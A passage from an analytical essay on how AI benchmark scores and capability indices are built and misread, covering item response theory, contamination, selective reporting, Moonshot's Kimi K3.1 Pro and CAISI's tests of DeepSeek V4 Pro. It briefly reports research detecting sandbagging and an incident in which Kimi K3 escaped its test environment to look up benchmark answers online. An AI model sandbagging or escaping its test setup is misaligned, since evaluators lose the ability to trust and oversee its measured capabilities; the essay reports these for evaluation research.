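The formula predicts a score of 69% for both models in both subjects, and all four predictions are off by 19 percentage points. Adding more questions would narrow the error bars around 0.80 but would not correct the predictions, because the error bars cover only chance variation in which answers were right. If the test instead had 50 mathematics questions and 150 coding questions, the coding specialist would lead by 0.91 units, or about 160 Elo-style points, even though neither model had changed.

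An evaluator can look for this problem by checking whether a model's pattern of answers is plausible for its estimated ability. A specialized model will miss easy questions in one subject and get hard ones right in another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used such a check to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately behaves differently during a test. They instructed models to be especially cautious on only some questions, and the check detected at least 80% of these cases while wrongly flagging 10% of normal models.

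Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the mathematics and software indices keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimate each model's capability from the benchmarks in one field. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, but less well elsewhere. Two models could both score 160 in mathematics but have general scores of 155 and 165. Domain scores are less certain than general scores because a model can receive a domain score with results on only two benchmarks in that field.

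### One dimension or several

If a single ability explained the scores on all benchmarks, ability estimates from different benchmarks would agree. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared such estimates for 6,612 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Estimates from ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, two sets of school science questions, correlated at 0.99. Most pairs among the ten benchmarks were highly correlated, and the main exception was BoolQ, a noisy test with yes-or-no answers.

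These models ranged from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and many of the checkpoints came from the same training runs. Such a wide range of models raises the correlations. The two ARC tests also measure the same subject by design. In a second experiment, with 12 larger models, abilities on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, correlated at 0.80. At that correlation, models that tied on one edition would still show 60% of the usual spread of abilities on the other, even though both editions have the same format and purpose. With only 12 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.42 to 0.94.

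Multidimensional item response theory gives each model several abilities and lets each question draw on them in different proportions:

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … − d).

Here d sets the difficulty, and each a is the weight of one ability. In the example of the two specialists, the mathematics questions would have a weight of 1 on the first ability and 0 on the second, and the formula would recover both profiles exactly. Because the formula adds the abilities, a strong one can make up for a weak one on any question that uses both.

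*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, fits four abilities to benchmark scores: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests). The four-ability model predicted held-out scores much better than a single-ability model did. But the data included nine groups of human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. Humans find abstract puzzles easy and graduate science questions hard, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, so some of the improvement may come from distinguishing humans from AI models.

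The same work shows why analysts often settle for one number. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, or about six for each test-taker. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. The researchers had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on earlier ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently. With so few scores, the analysis can show that one ability is not enough, but it cannot reliably show how two particular models differ.

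A single number is more clearly inadequate in safety testing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated abilities on each of their eight benchmarks and found that one factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, while three explained 77% and fitted well. The tendency to refuse harmful requests had a strong negative correlation with the tendency to answer harmless requests that look harmful. Two models could therefore have the same average over those tests even if one refuses too much and the other too little.

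### Questions that overlap

The error bars also assume that answers are independent once ability is known, so that success on one question doesn't help predict success on the next. This assumption fails when several questions concern the same passage or piece of software. Suppose 200 questions come in groups of five, and answers within a group still correlate at 0.5 among models of equal ability. The 200 questions then carry as much information as 200/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 67, independent ones. For two models near 50%, the interval around a tie widens from ±68 to ±118 Elo-style points. The same problem arises when an index combines related benchmarks.

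### Questions that favour one lab's models

A single scale also requires each question to be equally hard for all models of the same ability. Psychologists call violations of this requirement differential item functioning. Suppose lab A has trained its model on problems in the style of half the questions on a test, which makes those questions one unit easier for its model than for lab B's. All the questions have a difficulty of 0 for lab B's model. If both models score 50%, their estimated abilities are equal, but lab A's model is half a unit, or 87 Elo-style points, less able than lab B's on unfamiliar material.

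The usual way to detect such a difference is to choose anchor questions that appear fair to both groups, use them to put the groups on the same scale, and check whether the other questions are harder for one group. The anchors are essential because if every question favoured lab A's models, the result would look exactly like greater ability.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied this method to translated tests. They tested about 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems in 11 languages and a sample of MMLU in seven. After adjusting for some languages being harder overall, 48% of the mathematics questions and 32% of the MMLU questions differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. The average shifts were 1.14 and 1.50 units, more than twice the half-unit in the example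 above. The ranking of questions by difficulty was moderately stable across languages, but the ranking by discrimination was barely stable.

Model rankings were more consistent across languages than results for individual questions. When Dhar and colleagues used the simplest formula to select half of the questions in one language, the resulting model ranking correlated with the full ranking in another language at about 0.95 for mathematics and 0.88 for MMLU. Shifts in difficulty that affect all models equally do not change their order. Shifts that help one lab's models but not another's can distort comparisons between labs, and comparing languages does not measure these shifts.

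Evidence about labs is less direct. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares models' actual scores with the scores its equation predicts. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark made from real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. These differences are differential functioning at the level of whole benchmarks. If a Claude and a Gemini model of that generation had tied on SWE-bench Verified, the Gemini model would probably have had the higher overall capability.

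Takayama and Shimizu report that model families have different patterns of answers on MMLU. Their data came from two leaderboards that used different test procedures, and the estimated abilities shifted systematically between the two. Their method assumes that each question has the same difficulty and discrimination for every group of models, so it can't by itself show how much of a difference between families comes from biased questions.

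### Whether capability has a natural unit

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis argues that no existing scale measures amounts of AI capability. Tests can often show that one model is better than another, but measuring how much better requires units that mean the same thing all along the scale, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Epoch AI intends the ECI to have this property, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150.

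Lewis replies that those equal steps come from the S-shaped curve rather than the data. A straight line with flat ends fits the benchmark scores just as well (87% of the variation against 86%), so the data don't show which curve is right. Lewis concedes that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture. ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so replacing them with ranks gives a similar graph.

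A stricter analyst could use only questions with the same discrimination, so that each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. The resulting scale would measure how well a model answers test questions, but nobody knows how that relates to being good at mathematics or coding. A more cautious analyst could assume only that scores on each benchmark rise with ability, but the result would rank models without showing how far apart they are. Most indices fall between these extremes and, in Lewis's view, have both problems.

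METR's time horizon shows how much the choice of unit matters. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to the horizon, this increase was larger than all previous progress in AI combined. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a doubling of the horizon corresponded to about 5 points. By that conversion, the same increase is between 6 and 7 points on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150.

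The replies to the essay mostly accept its premise, and one reader wrote that nearly everyone who works on these measures agrees with it. Another argued that temperature is a less clean example than it seems, because thermometers based on different physical effects disagree between their calibration points, and a chemist or a physicist might reasonably prefer a different scale. In this reader's view, engineers manage without a natural unit by choosing measurements that predict the outcomes they need and regularly checking that they still do. Lewis also recommends specific questions over general ones, and considers economic measures such as revenue the least bad summary.

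If two models have exactly the same value on one scale, they also have the same value on any other scale that keeps the order. But a claim that they are equal to within some margin depends on the scale, since 5 points may be a small difference in one part of a scale and a large one in another. An evaluator can instead state the margin in terms of success on particular tasks. With a margin of 10 percentage points, models with ECI scores of 145 and 150 are about equal on WeirdML but far apart on ARC-AGI.

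## Experiments that train for one test or change its questions

Correlations and capability scales describe models as their developers released them. They can't show whether learning mathematics makes a model better at coding, because a lab that works on one usually works on the other too. Researchers can find out by training a model on one skill alone and then testing it on others. Such experiments address the third premise of the argument from a tie, that the skill tracks general capability. To test the second premise, that the score reflects skill and not preparation, researchers can write new questions or give every model the same preparation.

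### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups released small open models that they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on a comparatively small set of ChatGPT's answers. Some reported near parity with ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by building their own imitations from base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, using about 87,000 conversations and answers from public sources. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer, and rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

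On standard tests of knowledge and coding, the same models were no better than before training, and sometimes worse. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The imitations had mainly picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one in 13% of cases, and the most heavily trained imitation did in 81%. Crowd workers without expert knowledge often missed the factual errors in confident, well-organised answers.

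Gudibande and colleagues also trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 6,000 invented questions that resembled Natural Questions, and ChatGPT's answers to them. The model's score on Natural Questions rose from 20% to 27%, closing 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT. This narrow training brought a much weaker model close to parity on one test, but it gives no reason to expect the model to code as well as ChatGPT.

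"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" concluded that a model gets most of its ability from its original training and that a little fine-tuning mostly helps it use that ability. Labs now spend far more on later training, so this conclusion may not hold for current models. The paper's finding that imitation helps only on tasks the examples cover has held up better.

### Mathematics training by two methods

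Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems by different methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce worked solutions from a stronger model, Qwen3-32B. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and was trained to favor those that reached the right answer.

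The table gives average scores in percent. Huan and colleagues group planning with science, coding and medicine as "other reasoning", but the table lists it separately because its scores changed much more than the rest.

| Tests | Before training | Fine-tuned on a teacher's solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Planning (one test) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
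| Science, coding and medicine (three tests) | 36.6 | 37.5 | 46.2 |
| Conversation, instructions, common sense and false claims (four tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Both methods worked well for mathematics. With reinforcement learning, the average rose in all the other rows too. With the teacher's solutions, the average for science, coding and medicine hardly changed, though the fine-tuned model improved in science and got worse at coding. The average in the last row fell by more than half.

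The two models were trained from the same base on the same problems. They scored 37% and 38% on the 2025 edition of AIME, the American mathematics competition, but 22% and 41% on a coding test and 42% and 70% on a test of following instructions. The model that had learned from a teacher scored lower on both of those tests. An evaluator who saw only the AIME scores would not have known about these gaps.

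Some of that difference probably comes from the form of the answers. The fine-tuned model scored 2.3% on HaluEval, which asks whether a text contains made-up claims. Guessing yes or no should get about half of such questions right, so the model must usually have failed to give a usable answer. A user would still find it worse, but it may not have lost the underlying knowledge.

The gains need the same caution. Training on mathematics problems probably did not make the model six times better at planning, and its planning score rose by a similar amount under both methods. A base model has only learned to continue text, so any training that teaches it to work through a question and state an answer could raise its scores on many tests. Huan and colleagues also report an average of 60.0 for the reinforcement learning model on the "other reasoning" tests, but its four scores average 51.0.

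They found the same contrast among more than 20 reasoning models that other developers had released. Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently transferred more of their gains in mathematics to other tasks, while fine-tuned models often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. These models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the cause.

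One explanation is that reinforcement learning changes a model less than fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions does. It works on solutions the model already produces, so it can make good ones more likely without changing how the model writes about everything else. Measurements of the models' internal activity fit this explanation. On mathematics questions, the average shift was 8.5 units after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning mostly changed how readily the model used logical words such as "but" and "so", whereas fine-tuning also changed its use of many words unrelated to the task.

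### What transfer does to a tie

The earlier calculation about a lab that gives its model extra mathematics training assumed that the training did nothing for coding. Suppose instead that it raises the mathematics score by m points and the coding score by t points for each point gained in mathematics. When the model ties with a rival in mathematics, its expected deficit in coding shrinks from rm points, where r is the correlation between the tests, to

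(r − t)m.

If t equals r, the special training doesn't change what can be concluded from the tie. If t is smaller than r, the specially trained model is probably the weaker coder.

In the earlier example, with r = 0.73 and 5 extra points in mathematics, the deficit was nearly 4 points. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised the coding score by 0.42 points for each point gained in mathematics, which would cut the deficit to 1.6 points. Fine-tuning on a teacher model's solutions lowered the coding score by 0.35 points for each point gained, which would increase the deficit to 5.4. These rates aren't reliable because they come from one coding test in one experiment, and the formula assumes that scores on both tests are equally spread out. But the size of the deficit, and whether there is one, depends on how the lab raised its mathematics score, which outsiders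 often don't know.

### Removing a skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot ran the reverse experiment on a frontier-scale model by removing training material. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this further training grew. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Those tasks are hard to reconcile with Maier's comment that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose.

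Moonshot removed the security material from both stages but kept general coding tasks. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company did not want a model that anyone can download to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It then tested both versions on its own set of recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

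Removing the security material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still scored 47.7 points higher than K3, or 83% of the full 57.2-point gain. On the log-odds scale of item response theory, it kept 73% of the gain. General training in coding and tool use therefore seems to have made the model much better at hacking. However, Moonshot's filter may have missed some security material, and K3's original training, which the cuts did not affect, had presumably covered the subject already.

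The released model's other scores were mostly higher than K3's. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports Artificial Analysis results in which an overall capability index rose from 44 to 55 and a cyber skills index from 41 to 64. These figures do not show whether the cuts weakened other capabilities, because K3.1 Pro also had much more training than K3. Testing that would require the uncut version's scores on ordinary coding, but the published comparison covers only exploits.

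The experiment also shows that a developer's safety decision can reverse a ranking. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. The Kimi model without the removal scored about 5 points higher, and the released version scored about 5 points lower. An evaluator who used this test to judge the two companies' general progress would reach opposite conclusions depending on which Kimi version was tested. A narrow score understates a model's other abilities after deliberate removal, just as it overstates them after special training.

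Distillation may have had a similar effect on the earlier model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it as a possible reason for K3's weak results on exploit tests. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' finding that imitation helps only on tasks the examples cover, but nobody has tested the explanation by training K3 another way. Moonshot released K3 in July and its much stronger successor in October, so the weakness was also short-lived.

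### Three ways to inflate a score

All these experiments use a test score to measure skill. Three faults can inflate the score, and each needs a different remedy.

| Fault | Why the score is too high | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The model has seen the test's questions or close copies | Write new questions of equal difficulty |
| Training on the task | The model has practised this kind of question more than its rivals have | Give every model the same practice |
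| Selective reporting | The developer publishes the most favourable tests, settings or runs | Have someone else fix the tests and settings in advance |

Only contamination involves the test's own questions. Training on the task can be quite legitimate, and selective reporting does not require any false figure.

### Contamination and new questions

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of a test and would get a share p of the questions right by its own skill. If the memorised questions are no easier than the others, it scores m + (1 − m)p, which is too high by

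m(1 − p).

A model that can solve 40% of a test without help from memorisation, and has memorised the answers to a quarter of it, scores 55%. It ties with a model that can solve 55% and has memorised nothing, but on new questions it would be 15 points behind. If the first model could solve 95%, the same memorisation would add only about 1 point. Contamination therefore distorts scores most on hard tests, which people use to compare frontier models.

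Commercial models can memorise answers without learning much that they can use elsewhere. In *FineTuneBench* (2024), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI and Google models on questions about new facts, including some about invented people. After 30 passes through the material, OpenAI's models answered the trained questions almost perfectly. When the researchers changed the date in a question, all the models did poorly. On questions that used the new facts in another way, the best result was a rise from 38% to 45%, and no model improved at comparing two of the invented people.

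*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested models on GSM1k, a set of new problems that people wrote to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time did about as well on both sets, so their GSM8K scores reflected real skill at school mathematics. They may still have seen the GSM8K problems before, since a model that can solve nearly all of them gains almost nothing from memorising them.

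Matching the difficulty of the old questions is the hard part of writing new ones. Competitions such as AIME publish new problems every year, with no guarantee that they are as hard as last year's. The reinforcement learning model trained by Huan and colleagues scored 56% on the 2024 edition and 38% on the 2025 one. The older problems may have leaked into the base model's training data, or the newer ones may be harder. With 30 problems in each edition, chance alone could also produce a gap of that size.

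Making a test harder or correcting its errors does not remove contamination. MMLU-Pro has harder questions than MMLU and ten answer options instead of four, and MMLU-Redux fixes faulty questions. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that neither project systematically checked its questions against the text that models learn from.

Developers can search their training data for copied test questions, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists paraphrased questions and training sets derived from benchmarks among the things such a search misses. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) uses a more thorough search, comparing each of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, or about 5 million pairs, to find copied passages, near-duplicates and overlap in meaning. This search covers only the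 new training tasks, so it can't detect test questions in the underlying model's earlier training data.

Models that work as agents can also find the answers during the test. Constantin reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. New questions also help with this problem, as long as nobody has published their answers.

### Practice with the task

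Testing models on new questions doesn't remove the advantage of having trained on similar ones. Training on tasks in a computer terminal can give a model an advantage on Terminal-Bench, which tests such tasks, even if the training set contains none of the benchmark's questions. In experiments with GPT-2 Large, an early language model, training on other text from the same domain as the test data often raised scores as much as training on the test data itself.

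Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same task-related data before testing it, to correct for differences in how much the models had already practiced. Without this step, newer models seemed to get higher MMLU scores than older ones from the same amount of training compute. With it, newer and older models scored about the same for the same compute, so much of the apparent progress in efficiency had come from preparation for this kind of test. Fine-tuning also let smaller models do tasks that had seemed to become possible suddenly at a certain model size, so these "emergent" abilities no longer appeared as suddenly.

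If a model trained for a test ties with one that wasn't, the second should outscore the first once both have been trained for it. This helps explain why Zhang and colleagues found that benchmarks ranked models much more consistently after equal preparation.

Practice can matter so much because a model that can use a fact or skill in one type of question cannot always use it in another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed a language model through its training and checked when it could first use each fact in six question formats. Once the model could use a fact in one format, it could also use it in multiple-choice questions by the expected time in 72% of cases, but in sentence completion in only 32%. These figures exclude formats the model could not yet handle in general. Two models with the same multiple-choice score may therefore differ in how well they can use the same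 facts when no options are given.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* also applied its method, practice by reinforcement learning, to models fine-tuned for reasoning. These models started ahead of the base models, but the lead almost vanished once all the models had practised. Some of the gains from distillation remained. The researchers tested the method on questions held out of the practice to check that the models had not simply adapted to the test.

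This result casts doubt on some of the transfer that Huan and colleagues measured. If brief practice can make a base model score as well as a fine-tuned one, part of the apparent transfer from mathematics to other subjects may be familiarity with answering test questions. But practice by reinforcement learning may also teach real skills, in which case correcting for practice removes too much. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by repeating the transfer experiment with a model that already answers questions well.

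On the second premise, the experiments suggest that an uncorrected score reflects both skill and preparation, even when the developer has followed every rule. A tie is therefore better evidence of similar skill when both models had similar preparation than when they come from labs with different priorities.

### Selective reporting

A developer can create a tie by choosing which tests to report, without changing the model or the questions. Suppose a model trails a rival by an average of 12 points across 20 tests, and the gap has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the model will on average be level with its rival on the five tests where it compares best. A launch announcement that shows only those five would report parity, and every number in it could be correct.

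Choosing among versions of a model has a similar but smaller effect. If a lab tests ten equally good versions on 200 questions, and each score has an independent standard error of 2.1 points, the highest-scoring version will on average score about 3 points above its true level. *BAITBENCH* treats repeated use of the same test as a form of leakage, because the scores give the developer information about the answers.

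An ordinary comparison between models involves many choices, as in the figures Moonshot published for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier notes that Moonshot ran its own model at maximum reasoning effort and took rivals' scores from leaderboards, other companies' reports and its own runs. It gave zero to rivals' runs that looked up answers online, and it reported one coding test as a pass rate at a threshold it chose. Several of the other tests were Moonshot's own.

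These choices did not necessarily favour Moonshot. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the company reported 65.7% for its model, while Artificial Analysis measured 67%. The difference is too small to matter to a buyer, but Moonshot's figures put the model just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, while the independent result put it in the lead.

### Models trained on hundreds of skills

The controlled experiments used small models and short training. Gudibande and colleagues used models with up to 13 billion parameters, and Huan and colleagues used one with 14 billion, about a two-hundredth of the size of Kimi K3. Larger models may transfer more of what they learn, but these experiments can't show whether they do. Labs also don't usually train a finished product on mathematics alone. Fine-tuning might have damaged other skills much less if Huan and colleagues had mixed in examples of those skills.

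Labs also need less transfer between domains if they train a model on many domains directly. Kimi's launch post describes reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains" at once and reports consistent gains in every one. A model trained this way could be good at many things because its developer trained it on each of them, which is the "contingent" world that Burnham described. Its broad success would then be no evidence that skill in one domain had spread to another.

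Even so, the gains were very unequal. The table uses the Artificial Analysis scores that Franzen reports, and its last column converts each gain into the ability units of the simplest item response formula.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gain in ability units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding agents) | 13% | 67% | 2.6 |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 58% | 73% | 0.7 |
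| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47% | 52% | 0.2 |
| CritPt (physics) | 23% | 25% | 0.1 |
| SciCode (scientific coding) | 59% | 61% | 0.1 |

The largest and smallest gains are both in coding, at 54 points on Terminal-Bench and 2 on SciCode. If skill in one kind of coding automatically brought skill in the other, the SciCode score should have risen more. Part of the Terminal-Bench gain may instead reflect K3's lack of practice with such tasks.

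The same unevenness appears between models from different labs. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. On Terminal-Bench Science, a related test of scientific computing, they scored 38.1% and 63.3%. The models were tested under different conditions, but the conditions would have to differ a great deal to explain a 25-point gap. K3.1 Pro may have less of some ability that scientific work requires, or Moonshot may have trained it less on such work.

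## Government tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

Comparisons like Moonshot's are easier to interpret when one evaluator runs every model on tests it chose before seeing any results. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has done this with several Chinese models. It found large gaps in other areas between models that tie in mathematics.

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. Its parent institute, NIST, says it was re-established as CAISI in June 2025 under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Its mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to sign voluntary testing agreements with developers, lead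 unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assess American and "adversary" systems. President Trump's AI Action Plan also directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models.

### Nine tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026, with results from nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were held-out tests. One was PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI built, in which a model must rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. The ARC Prize Foundation supplied the other, a "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that a few outside parties may have seen. The cyber test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, has 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system.

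| Domain and test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber: CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software: SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Software: PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Science: FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science: GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Abstract reasoning: ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% | no score |
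| Mathematics: OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Mathematics: PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Mathematics: SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| Overall, in Elo-style points | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro matches or beats Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all five science and mathematics tests, but trails it by 14 points on the cyber test, 16 on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. Anyone who had seen only the science and mathematics results would have concluded that the two models were equally capable.

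DeepSeek's closest match in the table is GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. The two score within 3 points of each other on all five cyber, software and science tests, and DeepSeek leads by 3 to 7 points in mathematics. Apart from the missing ARC-AGI-2 score, their results are close to general parity in the stricter sense of a matching profile. CAISI relied on this similarity when it compared costs. On tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, its costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

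The limits of these mathematics tests are even clearer in a comparison of two American models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. Opus leads by only 2 points on each of the three tests but by 250 points overall, which corresponds to about four times the odds of success on a given question.

Some of the gaps are also imprecise. In its July report on another model, CAISI gave a standard error of 5.4 points for DeepSeek's PortBench score and 4.0 points for that of Opus 4.8, which scored about the same as Opus 4.6. If the standard error for Opus 4.6 is also about 4 points, its true lead over DeepSeek on PortBench could be anywhere from 3 to 29 points.

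The standard errors for mathematics seem too small for a comparison of general skill. DeepSeek's scores on PUMaC and SMT, which have 113 problems between them, each have a standard error of 1.3 points. The usual formula gives that figure if the model tried each problem four times and every attempt counted as a new problem. Four attempts at one problem give less information about general mathematical skill than attempts at four different problems, so the error for other problems of this kind could be up to twice as large, or 2.6 points. DeepSeek's leads of 1 and 2 points on these tests would be smaller than that.

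### Two months or eight

The two-month lag comes from the tests DeepSeek selected, on which V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The eight-month lag comes from CAISI's suite, on which V4 performed about as well as GPT-5. CAISI committed to its suite in advance, so it did not pick tests because DeepSeek did badly on them. It also reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond, so a faulty setup is an unlikely explanation. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the choice of tests.

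One of CAISI's charts compares the benchmarks DeepSeek reported with only those from CAISI's suite "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models". Choosing tests by their results exaggerates the contrast. The eight-month estimate does not have this flaw because it uses the whole suite.

DeepSeek V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test that developers have long been able to practise on, and by 16 on PortBench, which they have never seen. GPT-5.4 mini shows almost the same pattern, with deficits of 6 and 19 points. Both companies may have prepared their models for the public test, or the PortBench gaps may be larger because rewriting a whole tool demands more than fixing one reported bug. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

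The eight-month lag is also an average of very different results. In mathematics, V4 matched a two-month-old model, so a lag calculated from mathematics alone would be about two months or less.

### How a 199-point lead fits the table

Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of DeepSeek on CAISI's Elo-style scale, so its odds of success on every question should be about 3.1 times DeepSeek's (10^(199/400)). If the errors in the two scores are independent, the lead is uncertain by about 39 points either way, and the ratio is between 2.5 and 3.9.

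No test in the table shows an advantage that large. The highest odds ratio of the nine is 2.0, on ARC-AGI-2, where Opus's odds are 63/37 = 1.70 and DeepSeek's are 46/54 = 0.85. The ratio is 1.9 on PortBench, 1.8 on the cyber test, 1.3 on SWE-Bench Verified and 1.1 on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek leads on the other four tests, so the ratio is below 1, and on OTIS-AIME it is 0.36.

Part of the explanation is that a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose that half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and that model A is 199 points ahead of model B:

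| | Model B | Model A | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 90% | 96.6% | 3.1 |
| Hard half | 10% | 25.9% | 3.1 |
| Whole test | 50% | 61.2% | 1.6 |

Model A's odds of answering correctly are 3.1 times model B's on every question, but only 1.6 times B's when calculated from total scores. If B solved 95% of the easy half and 5% of the hard half, the total-score ratio would fall to 1.3, and A would lead by only 6 percentage points. If B had a 50% chance on every question, A would lead by 26 points.

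With each domain weighted equally, Opus 4.6 averages 70.7% in CAISI's table and DeepSeek averages 63.1%. CAISI uses the one-parameter formula, so a model's estimated ability depends only on its weighted total. A lead of less than 8 percentage points can therefore become 199 points on the scale if most questions are either very easy or very hard for both models.

Comparing GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.6 provides a partial check. GPT-5.5 leads on all nine tests, so there are no opposite strengths to cancel out. Its overall lead of 261 points implies a ratio of 4.5, but on seven of the tests the ratio is between 1.1 and 2.9. Something is lowering the ratios for this pair too, and mixed difficulty would have that effect.

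But mixed difficulty can't explain why DeepSeek leads on four tests. It can move a ratio of 3.1 towards 1 but not below it, so under the formula Opus should have the higher expected score on every test. Either DeepSeek was lucky on those four or it has real strengths that a single number averages away.

The scale also includes results that are not in the table, since CAISI fitted it to 16 benchmarks and 35 models. CAISI's July report names six older tests that it uses in the same way, including MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and two cyber tests. If Opus 4.6 did much better than DeepSeek on such tests, they would widen its lead. The lead also depends on how the tests are weighted. ARC-AGI-2, where Opus has its largest lead in percentage points, counts three times as much as each mathematics test because it is the only abstract reasoning test in the table.

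To find out how much each of these contributes, an analyst would need every model's result on every question, but CAISI's tables contain only averages. With the full results, the analyst could estimate how widely the questions vary in difficulty, then refit the scale without the older tests or with other weights. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, recommend explicit statistical models partly because such models estimate question difficulty, which CAISI's tables don't include.

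In May, CAISI said it planned to release a fuller account of its method "in the near future", along with a detailed description of PortBench. The July report added a one-page appendix with the formula. In early December 2026, NIST's list of the centre's updates included neither the fuller account nor the PortBench description.

### GLM-5.2

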